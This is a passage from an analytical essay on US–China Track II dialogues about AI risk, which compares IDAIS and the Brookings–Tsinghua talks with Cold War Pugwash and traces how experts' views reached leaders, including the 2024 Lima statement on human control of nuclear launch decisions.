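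Some contacts depend on individuals more than on a standing group. Scott Singer convenes Track II dialogues from the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, according to the biography published with Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research chief, co-chairs a separate private channel. In April 2026 Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, who came from other organisations. Kelly had worked for the FBI and the National Security Council, Beall for the Pentagon's AI centre and Elmgren for OpenAI. They spoke at two public forums about AI systems escaping human control, but their account, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), says some of their most substantive conversations took place in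 hallways, over meals and in private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. Such visits can start relationships, but they are not yet a scientist channel because nobody has committed to meeting again.

The table compares five dialogues that have met repeatedly and whose organisers or participants are public.

| Dialogue | Organisations involved | Participants | Meetings | Published output |
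|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Safe AI Forum, with a local host | AI scientists, governance experts, a few company staff | 5, October 2023 to April 2026 | Signed statement each time |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Brookings, CISS | Former officials and security experts | 14, October 2019 to February 2026 | Glossary of AI terms |
| China–Europe | CISS, Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Chinese and European experts | 5 since 2024 | Summary of outcomes |
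| Digital economy | National Committee, China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, academics, industry | 8, latest October 2025 | Joint recommendations and delegates' names |
| Track 1.5 | Asia Society, Chinese agencies and think tanks | Officials, business people, academics | 3 since 2023 | Proposed areas of cooperation |

### Who is missing

In 2024, Xu and Sun complained that foreign-policy and military people dominated the talks, and warned that this could narrow the discussion to geopolitics. They argued that scientists would turn the discussion towards problems the two sides could solve together, such as how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, and would find it easier to keep politics out. Sun is a fellow at CISS, which runs the Chinese half of the longest AI dialogue, so the complaint came partly from inside that institution.

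The complaint fits the security dialogues better than IDAIS, where most signatories are researchers. Even the security dialogues have become more technical, and the Munich round discussed alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. But a discussion of alignment among former diplomats may include no one who has trained a large model. Participants in the digital economy dialogue seem to have noticed this gap, because in 2025 they recommended a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and AI safety experts.

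IDAIS is the easiest series to check for people who build such models, because it publishes signatories' affiliations. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 58 people who signed at least one of the first four statements. Only five worked at companies that develop large general-purpose models: Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of Stepfun. None of the five signed at the first meeting, and two signed at each of the next three. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, is listed as an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI.

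Company staff have met Chinese experts elsewhere, with less publicity. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had held two private meetings in Geneva in 2023 with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions. The public lists therefore understate contact between the companies and Chinese experts, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

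The people who advise governments are harder to count. China Focus says the researchers at IDAIS are the same people who advise their governments on AI. Eight of the 58 signatories had a listed role in a government body or as an adviser to governments or international organisations. Two worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has direct ties to the Chinese government, and two at Singaporean public bodies. The others included Bengio, for his work on the International AI Safety Report, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sat on a United Nations advisory body. None had a listed role in the US government.

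The affiliations don't include past offices or informal advisory roles. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the four statements but is listed without any title. Even so, the claim that IDAIS participants advise their governments has more visible support on the Chinese side than on the American side.

A small survey by Kimmel suggests how this may affect the participants' outlook. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. Kimmel found the respondents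 mainly through his own contacts, and thirteen people cannot represent either community. Still, the difference is what one would expect if many of today's participants have never negotiated with Beijing.

### Size, continuity and technical standing

Today's scientists' dialogue, IDAIS, is about as large as Pugwash was at the start. Between 19 and about 33 people signed each of the first four IDAIS statements, and 22 attended the first Pugwash conference. IDAIS also meets roughly as often as Pugwash did in its early years. It has nothing like the network of working groups and symposia that Pugwash later ran, but the Safe AI Forum has begun to hold smaller events, including a workshop with Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026. A Brookings–Tsinghua round, with more than 40 people, is larger than the 1967 Moscow session of Doty's group, which had 26 including observers.

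IDAIS membership has become steadier. About half of those who signed in Beijing and Venice had signed before, and at the Shanghai meeting 21 of 32 had, including four people from the organising bodies. Apart from organisers, only the four conveners and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, took part in all of the first four meetings. This regular core is international, and only Russell and Hadfield now work in the United States, both at universities. Doty's committee, by contrast, had a whole American delegation that also met by itself.

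Today's channels overlap in membership, as the Cold War ones did. Four people who signed IDAIS statements, including Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also took part in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an attempt to agree priorities for safety research, as did Neil Davison of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Heide and Tse, who founded or co-founded the Safe AI Forum and Concordia, both spent time at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Shared training helped the founders of Pugwash get on, and it may help today's organisers too, but it may also make it harder for them to notice whom they have left out.

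None of these relationships has lasted as long as the best Cold War ones. IDAIS was two and a half years old when it met in London, and at that age Pugwash had not yet managed to hold its Moscow conference. Only the Brookings–Tsinghua group, at about seven years, has a public record comparable in length to that of Doty's group, which held full sessions for eleven years. CISS reports how many people attend a round but does not name them all, so outsiders cannot tell how many have stayed throughout.

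IDAIS matches Pugwash in scientific reputation. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed three of its first four statements. But many of the physicists at the Cold War meetings had inside knowledge of their country's nuclear programme. The most eminent people at IDAIS are professors whose research made modern AI possible, while companies now train the most powerful models. The professors can explain why a model might deceive its developers, but they will often have to rely on those developers to find out whether an unreleased model has done so.

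The Chinese delegations have come closer to filling this gap. They included four of the five company signatories, while the fifth, Bowman, came from an American firm. If a system behaved dangerously inside another American laboratory, the American participants might learn of it no sooner than their Chinese colleagues.

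## How what experts say reaches leaders

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who had advised John F. Kennedy's campaign, attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960. Early the next year he became Kennedy's science adviser. Walt Rostow, an MIT economic historian who also attended, became deputy national security adviser. According to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who also worked for Kennedy, the two men had visited a Soviet deputy foreign minister during the trip and urged him to release two captured American airmen. The Soviets freed the airmen days after the inauguration, though they may well have wanted to please the new president anyway.

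### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Wiesner already belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee and did not owe the job to Pugwash. Eisenhower had brought the committee into the White House in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It had fewer than twenty members, most of them university scientists who kept their ordinary jobs and met about two days a month. They held security clearances and ran panels on subjects such as missiles and nuclear testing. The chairman was normally the president's full-time science adviser.

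This committee was the main route to the president for American scientists who met Soviet colleagues. A member back from a conference could tell the chairman, who could tell the president. A scientist outside the committee needed only a friend on it to pass a message along. Because members saw secret information, they could also judge whether a Soviet colleague's remark was new or important, even if they could not tell him so. Doty and two other participants in his group's 1967 Moscow session had served on the committee.

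Henry Kissinger, who was also at that session, became Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969. He continued to consult Doty and a small circle of scientists about arms control, so the group could reach the White House through personal acquaintance as well as through the committee.

Both routes depended on the president. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. When the National Academy of Sciences began its talks with Soviet academicians in 1981, the American participants had no comparable body to report to. Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983 after consulting very few scientists.

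### The Soviet route

Each Soviet delegation's report on its trip went up through officials, so scientists could be read by someone in authority without having a friend in the leader's office. Those officials could summarise the report, add comments or ignore it, and the scientists writing it had to consider how it might affect their next trip. The Soviet route was therefore more regular than the American one, but probably less candid.

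A few scientists could go around it because the state depended on their work. Topchiev and his colleagues, for example, took Szilard's proposal straight to Khrushchev. Evgeny Velikhov had the best access because he advised Mikhail Gorbachev directly. He travelled with Gorbachev to the summits in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, and helped win permission for American scientists to install seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site.

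American and Soviet scientists rarely had their best access to leaders at the same time. Wiesner could speak to Kennedy in 1961, when his Soviet counterparts mostly wrote reports. Velikhov could speak to Gorbachev in 1986, when the American scientists he knew best were critics of Reagan's policy. Their access was probably most closely matched in December 1967, when current and former members of the president's committee met academicians who sat beside Soviet defence officials.

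### Chinese experts and the Party leadership

Like Soviet leaders, China's leaders have an advantage in hearing from experts, because universities, academies and think tanks send them internal reports. A leader may write a comment on a report, which its authors take as a sign of influence. Both the reports and the comments are usually confidential, so outsiders know very little about what leaders read, though they know something about the posts that Chinese participants hold.

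| Expert | Posts and contacts on record | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua professor and IDAIS convener; Xi Jinping replied to a letter from him in June 2024 | That he has advised Xi on AI risks |
| Xue Lan | Named in 2019 to chair an AI governance committee under the science ministry; has been a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet | That his advice on AI reaches the top leaders |
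| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; later chaired the legislature's foreign affairs committee | That serving officials act on her views |
| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of the committee Xue chairs | That he has a route beyond the ministry |
| Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning | Lectured the Politburo on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025 | That either man advises it regularly |

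Yao's letter is the only personal exchange with Xi in the table. Yao wrote it to mark twenty years since he had returned to teach at Tsinghua, and Xi's published reply was about training talented scientists and doing original research. The exchange shows that Xi holds Yao in high regard, which would help Yao get a hearing in a crisis. But it is not evidence that Xi has accepted, or even heard, Yao's views on dangerous AI.

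Xue has the clearest formal role. His committee produced China's first official principles for AI governance in 2019, and as a State Council counsellor he may send advice to the government's leaders. But the committee answers to one of several ministries that deal with AI. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and a confidant of Xi, coordinates technology and AI policy, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). If Xue's advice went through the science ministry to Ding and then to Xi, he would be three steps from the top, although he may also have informal routes.

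The start of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue shows Fu's importance more clearly. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, recounts in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025) that the Americans approached Fu, the former vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, after a session on AI at a Beijing forum in July 2019. They asked her whether the two countries could hold a dialogue, and the first round took place that October. As a former vice minister, she would have known whom to consult before agreeing, and Chinese officials could trust her not to embarrass them. She was still urging cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at Munich in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina. The newsletter cautions that Chinese experts'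 views help shape debate at home but are not government policy.

The Politburo lectures come closest to the access that American science advisers had. China's most powerful officials listen to a scientist for part of a morning or afternoon, and the scientist also offers suggestions. At the 2025 session, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. But the Party chooses the subject and the speaker, and neither Gao nor Zheng made his name in AI safety. The lectures prove that leaders want to hear about AI from scientists, but what Yao or Zeng learns from a foreign colleague may still not reach them.

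### American experts and the White House

The president still has a council of science advisers, which George H. W. Bush set up in 1990, but none of the four IDAIS conveners has served on it. No public record shows that they regularly brief the president or his closest aides. Russell and Bengio are famous enough that an official would probably take their call. Fame is less useful in an emergency than a standing appointment, because someone in the White House first has to decide to take the call.

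Former officials have a more reliable route. One American in the military AI dialogue told DefenseScoop that people like him can "just go talk to our old colleagues and basically debrief over a beer". The group also met more formally with officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices before its May 2024 meeting in Thailand, and planned to see them again afterwards. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has a similar link through Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, who by January 2025 had led the American delegation for about two years.

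Such contacts weaken when the presidency changes hands, because the old colleagues leave too. A former Biden official may know whom to call in the Pentagon but nobody in Trump's inner circle. Edelman makes a modest claim for the Brookings talks, telling Brookings that Track II can never claim more access than official talks and at best offers better ideas than governments would otherwise have.

The heads of technology companies are in a different position. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* reports that Elon Musk attended the state banquet during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and a Fudan University report shows that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was there too. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "very good partners" of the government, in an interview that Geopolitechs' *China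 Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces. In September 2026 company heads and the president signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI.

For a safety researcher at one of these firms, the shortest route to the president may therefore be two steps, through the chief executive. But the chief executive has a business to protect and may be reluctant to pass on a warning about the firm's own product. Wiesner had political loyalties, but he was not in the business of selling missiles. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recognised this difficulty when he advised the government to draw on developers' expertise in talks with China while bearing in mind that they have interests of their own.

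Chris Meserole, a researcher who helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for firms that build the most advanced models. He had taken part in about eleven rounds of the dialogue by early 2025, so he is one of the few people who know both the Chinese experts and the firms. Because companies control the systems, his connections could matter as much as a friend in the White House would.

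Wealthy people can also try to reach a leader without any channel. In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates hoped to meet Xi later in the year and propose global measures against AI risks, according to AsiaOne's *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026). He thought China might agree to restrict releases of dangerous models if the United States did so first. Such a meeting could present an idea to Xi within an hour, but it would not give Chinese and American scientists a way to check the idea together beforehand or follow it up.

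### Officials who use the unofficial channel

Craig Mundie comes closest to linking expert dialogue with government. The former Microsoft executive co-chairs a US–China Track II dialogue on AI, sat on Obama's council of science advisers, and wrote a book about AI with Kissinger and former Google head Eric Schmidt. In early September 2026, as the two governments prepared for official talks, Chen reported that Mundie had become an important behind-the-scenes go-between and was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals.

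The report does not specify which proposals he took to them, but it does describe one idea Washington had floated: asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI. An intermediary could find out whether Beijing would reject such an idea before any American official had to propose it. If Beijing did, both governments could say they had never discussed it.

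Mundie's background at Microsoft probably helps him get meetings in China. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the company's relationship with Beijing was among the deepest of any foreign technology company. That relationship could also make some people in Washington wonder about his interests. The account of his role as go-between comes from a single anonymous source, and neither government has publicly described the role. It is also unclear whether anyone else in his dialogue knew what he was doing.

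If the account is right, Mundie has better access than any scientist who convenes IDAIS. But he was carrying the government's ideas to the Chinese, while the scientists want to bring a shared concern to their own governments, which is what people usually praise Pugwash for. The same person can do both, as Wiesner and Rostow did in Moscow, but a government that values an envoy will not necessarily listen to his colleagues' advice.

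Biden's officials used Track II in much the same way. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the senior China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that the administration used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how military talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. It then took the results into official negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Beran's account is unusually good evidence that ideas moved from Track II into official talks, because she is describing what she and her colleagues did.

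### Who produced the 2024 nuclear statement?

When Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account kept by The American Presidency Project. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. People in today's expert dialogues cite this achievement most readily, so we should ask how much they contributed to it.

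Kahl told the Brookings audience that human control of nuclear launch decisions had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the talks, went further and credited the presidents' progress to the glossary of AI terms the group had published that August. Jack Shanahan, from the military AI dialogue, told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at Track II. All three had given time or money to these efforts, and none described an official picking up the idea from a meeting.

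American and Chinese experts agreed before their governments did that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva talks of May 2024, reported that the two teams already shared this view. They had approached the subject through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote some of these scenarios so that nobody could tell which country was which. One of the first combined AI with nuclear use. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that, but found that an imaginary case let people discuss what they would otherwise have avoided. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

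The two sides had also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole thought were among the most useful things the group did. If each country believes that the other doesn't understand the dangers, people at home can argue that there is no point in being careful. He believed the memos helped participants answer that argument. On the Chinese side, more than twenty experts contributed to the project and held their own meetings, so what the group learned could spread beyond the people who travelled.

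The American government had already committed itself to human control of nuclear decisions, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out, so it did not need Track II to suggest the idea. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out to make the principle global in a 2023 speech reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Shortly before the Woodside summit, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told Breaking Defense (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023) that the White House wanted to engage Beijing on limiting AI in nuclear command. Another expert interviewed for the article thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". The hard part was getting China to state the principle jointly with the United States.

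At Woodside the presidents agreed to hold official talks on AI risks but set up no formal discussions on nuclear command. Sullivan was to continue the conversation with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Here too, accounts differ on who did the preparation. An anonymous participant in the military AI dialogue told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's results without Track II, because officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. Sullivan told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for the two presidents. Both accounts could be true, since experts may have made the subject familiar to the officials who then prepared the proposal.

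### The Geneva meeting

The official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the Chinese account translated by Geopolitechs. The Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks. According to Singer, the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who hoped to get export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also say the discussion drifted into trade and politics because of a mismatch between technical and political delegations.

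The two delegations differed less in their membership than in who led them and what they had come for. China's also included its science and industry ministries, its internet regulator and its economic planning agency, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), while Chhabra and Center were national security officials, not AI researchers. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing saw the talks as a way to support the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been, and so put its America department in charge, with the technical agencies assisting. Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing AI risk. Given Beijing's view, it made sense for the Chinese to protest against American restrictions on their AI industry, as they did. Chhabra said afterwards that the talks were no place to negotiate over those restrictions.

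Better preparation might have exposed this disagreement before the Geneva meeting. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast. Yet *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the same dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for Geneva. The dialogue had focused on the substance of AI and security. Just before Geneva, Brookings proposed that the governments discuss military AI, attacks on infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes, but did not mention export controls. Either the experts had not learned that Beijing would insist on raising export controls, or they could not get the officials to prepare for that.

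Geneva did not settle the nuclear question either. In June Chhabra said that China did not accept the American position on keeping AI away from launch decisions, according to The Washington Times (2024). AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that about a hundred countries attended a summit on military AI in Seoul in September, and that China did not sign the resulting declaration, which called for human control over "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons. Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had agreed to the basic principle at least five months earlier, but their agreement was not enough to commit their government.

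### What changed before Lima

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that the one-sentence statement took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that Beijing was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing with Washington would put some distance between China and Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two countries were negotiating only when and where to state the policy, since each had its own reasons to keep humans in control. On that reading, the main obstacle was diplomatic, and only officials could remove it.

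The wording is slight evidence that the experts influenced the Lima statement. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Brookings–Tsinghua principle did. The Seoul text was broader, as was the American government's own 2022 policy, which also covered the steps that inform a president's decision. Perhaps the experts had found the version that Beijing could accept. But two negotiators would also naturally settle on the narrower wording if one of them objected to the longer version, and Sullivan's 2023 speech had already focused on who authorises a launch.

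The order of events also doesn't prove that Geneva led to Lima. The aisafetychina newsletter describes the nuclear statement as a product of the May talks, while Sullivan remembers those talks as an important step that had no significant results. His exchanges with Wang continued throughout, and he has more reason than most to stress what officials did. He calls Track II discussions valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments.

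The experts therefore probably contributed by making the subject easier for officials to discuss, especially in China. They had shown that Chinese specialists would talk about AI and nuclear weapons with Americans and accept a common principle. Proving a greater influence would require evidence that a Chinese participant's report changed an official's mind between September and November 2024. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had moved, he said he could not speak for its decision-making and told them to ask the Chinese, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

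## Whether the experts are believed, abroad and at home

A Western scientist who brought home a message from a Soviet colleague first had to decide whether the colleague meant it. Soviet delegates to Pugwash had directives to follow, so a remark over dinner might be a private opinion or official policy. The scientist then had to persuade people at home, some of whom thought anyone who dined with Soviet delegates was a fool or worse.

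### Judging what a Soviet colleague meant

The topic of conversation was one guide to how frankly a Soviet scientist was speaking. In October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, Aleksandr Topchiev visited Bertrand Russell in the Welsh village of Chirk to discuss the planned conference, and Russell asked him about Hungary. According to Topchiev's notes, quoted by Lüscher in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), he replied that he could hardly give a correct account because no Soviet newspapers were available and the English ones contradicted each other. This was plainly not a frank opinion, but he talked much more readily about the dangers of nuclear weapons.

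On nuclear questions, however, Soviet scientists' private convictions often matched official policy. In September 1957 the chemist Nikolai Semenov told more than 2,000 scientists and scholars in Moscow how happy Soviet scientists were that their government shared their views on banning nuclear tests. He may well have believed it, but a foreigner could not tell whether the belief or the policy had come first. At the Pugwash conference in Kitzbühel, Austria, a year later, Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev. Some Western scientists took it as proof that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated the government's position. Topchiev, who had an obvious interest in reporting a success, told the Academy that his delegation had persuaded them that the telegram instead showed how much influence scientists had on the government.

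Western scientists had reason to listen in either case. If Topchiev was speaking for himself, they could learn which arguments a loyal Soviet scientist found persuasive and might repeat in Moscow. If he was following instructions, they could learn what the leadership wanted them to hear, and the leadership would probably hear their reply. Victor Weisskopf could therefore value the meetings while doubting the delegates' independence, but he could not treat what they told him as confirmation of their government's claims.

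Jerome Wiesner's experience shows how hard it was to check such messages. After the 1960 Moscow conference, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing. When the Senate considered the test ban treaty two years later, conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of "lying" to Wiesner in Moscow. Rubinson, who recounts the hearings, also quotes a 1987 letter in which Wiesner called these contacts very important to his efforts for a test ban. The Soviet scientists may have deceived him, or they may have been sincere and not known what their government would do the following year. A personal friendship could help Wiesner judge whether a colleague was honest, but not how much the colleague knew.

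Shared vocabulary caused trouble too. Russell and Topchiev both spoke of scientists' responsibility to prevent nuclear war, but Lüscher explains that for Soviet scientists this responsibility also included helping to build a communist society. They therefore could not separate it from the Party's foreign policy in the way Russell hoped to.

### Interest in place of trust

After senators listed the treaties that the Soviet Union had broken, Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, replied that the test ban was "not standing upon the foundation of trust". Edelman similarly said that mutual interest, not trust, sustains the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. He told Brookings that the United States and China both fear sleepwalking into a conflict because of AI, and that both worry about terrorists or other non-state groups using it to make biological weapons or attack computer networks.

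Participants can also judge a claim by whether the speaker gains if they believe it. A Chinese expert who reports that Beijing fears AI-assisted bioterrorism has little reason to invent a fear that any government might have. A claim that a Chinese company's new model passed all its safety tests deserves more caution, because the company benefits if foreigners believe it. Edelman thought it significant to hear from Beijing that the government could not keep up with the technology, and officials seldom gain by admitting that they are behind.

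Edelman's account may reflect his audience. Former officials who talk to China have to convince sceptics in Washington that they are not naive, and "mutual interest" sounds more hard-headed than "trust". After seven years of meetings, some participants may trust each other more than they would say publicly.

Participants in the American–Chinese dialogue on military AI found that both countries would want to know why an automated weapon had killed someone by mistake, but neither would let the other lead the investigation. A former American official in the group asked how each side could be confident that the other would find the fault and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. According to DefenseScoop, the group's answer was to work on standards for investigating accidents. If both militaries followed such standards, neither would have to rely only on the other's word.

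### Two meanings of "AI safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An American researcher who talks about AI safety usually means preventing a system from causing serious harm, by itself or in the hands of a criminal. A Chinese official discussing the *anquan* of AI may mean that too, but also preventing data leaks, dependence on foreign suppliers or text that threatens political stability. The two can therefore agree that AI safety is urgent while having different problems in mind.

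The military AI group had a similar difficulty. Jack Shanahan said the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in print. Where Americans wrote "system", the Chinese text seemed to mean "platform". Shanahan thought the task was closer to interpretation than translation, because each side also had to find out how the other used each word.

Other disagreements would remain even if translation were perfect. Washington and Beijing can disagree, for example, about whether releasing a powerful model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, is proliferation or responsible sharing. Many American specialists worry about such releases because the developer cannot take the model back if it proves dangerous. Chinese companies have released many open models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI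 escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers promote them partly as a safety measure, since cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work. Zhou (周, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, presents open models as part of China's effort to balance development with governance, and contrasts this with an American tendency to treat AI as a tool of national security.

Kwan Yee Ng, who leads international governance work at Concordia AI in Beijing, sees disagreement over containment as the main obstacle to common ground. She said in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* that one side regards AI as a proliferation risk to contain, while the other regards containment as an attack on a general-purpose technology.

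In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the two sides may not mean the same thing by it. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve it for systems that far surpass humans. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) gives his impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence in the researchers' sense. If he is right, a Chinese engineer and an American one could both endorse a "super intelligence" dialogue while only the American expected it to cover machines that nobody could control.

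### Pugwash under suspicion

In May 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee released a 139-page staff study of Pugwash, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed the study's fifteen conclusions in a newsletter. The staff alleged that supporters of communist causes had helped found the conferences, that Cyrus Eaton's money had made them possible and that Moscow used them to discredit American nuclear policy. They described the Soviet participants as disciplined representatives of the Party and the military establishment, while the Americans came only as individuals and had far less political and diplomatic experience. The staff also complained that the organisers had sent the full proceedings to Khrushchev but never published them in the United States. They believed most of the American scientists did not understand what they were dealing with.

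Rubinson attributes the study to Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, who called the meetings "communist conclaves", though the newsletter lists James Eastland of Mississippi as the subcommittee's chairman. Rubinson notes that the study relied on favourable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*.

The Senate staff were right that the Party controlled the Soviet delegations and wanted to use the conferences for propaganda. This does not show that the Americans were dupes, and their quarrels with the Soviet delegates at the 1960 conference suggest they were not. Even the staff conceded that their charge of enforced unanimity might not apply to that meeting.

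The study did little immediate damage, because Wiesner was already in the White House and Kennedy valued scientific advice. The charges had more effect on Lyndon Johnson, who once said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd ever accused him of being soft on communism. In September 1964 Doty and Wiesner cabled from the Pugwash conference in Czechoslovakia to ask for a presidential greeting like those Kennedy had sent. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy replied that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. A State Department official had privately warned Bundy about "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery" in an election year. Rubinson finds little evidence that Johnson risked a serious attack. But the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee was still interested in Pugwash, since its staff produced a second study, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), which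 reviewed the movement as of that October.

Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, complained to Bernard Feld that the 1964 Pugwash conference had produced a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Feld answered that discussions with some of the most influential scientists in Eastern Europe justified conceding a small propaganda advantage. The physicist Alvin Weinberg thought Feld was too quick to dismiss the problem. Weinberg argued that Pugwash was most useful as a place to try out ideas that the State Department was still discussing informally, and that it could not serve that purpose if the department lost interest. Feld felt that people in Washington were treating the next conference, in Venice in 1965, as a test, so he took more of what he called the "establishment" attitude there than he would have liked. Thompson still found the conference's statements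 too critical of the United States.

British officials shared these doubts. In 1963 the Foreign Office asked the Americans who would attend that year's Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik and whether Washington planned to feed official views into it. In 1965 the Foreign Office and the State Department agreed that Pugwash should become more scientific and less political. British scientists were friendlier but divided. In a survey by Joseph Rotblat, 48 per cent of respondents favoured Pugwash, 27 per cent opposed it and the rest were indifferent.

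The American group also faced suspicion of being funded by the CIA. In 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had secretly funded many academic and cultural organisations. Linus Pauling, the chemist and peace campaigner, claimed without evidence that Pugwash had received $100,000 from it. Feld assured his colleagues that the foundations used by the CIA had all turned Pugwash down, and joked that the agency must have thought the group too unreliable or too ineffectual. According to Rubinson, the American leaders worried more about this charge than about the claim that they served Moscow. Their concern makes sense if they wanted to keep their foreign colleagues' trust, because an American known to follow official advice, though safer in Washington, would have been less interesting to a Russian who wanted an independent opinion.

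Soviet delegates also needed credibility at home, and much of it came from the Party's vetting and supervision. This oversight gave officials some reason to accept the delegates' reports, even if it made the reports less candid. A Soviet scientist was therefore less likely than an American to be publicly accused of disloyalty, but was less free to report that the other side had a point.

### American objections to dialogue with China

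American critics of AI dialogue mainly accuse Beijing of using talks to play for time, gather information and weaken export controls.

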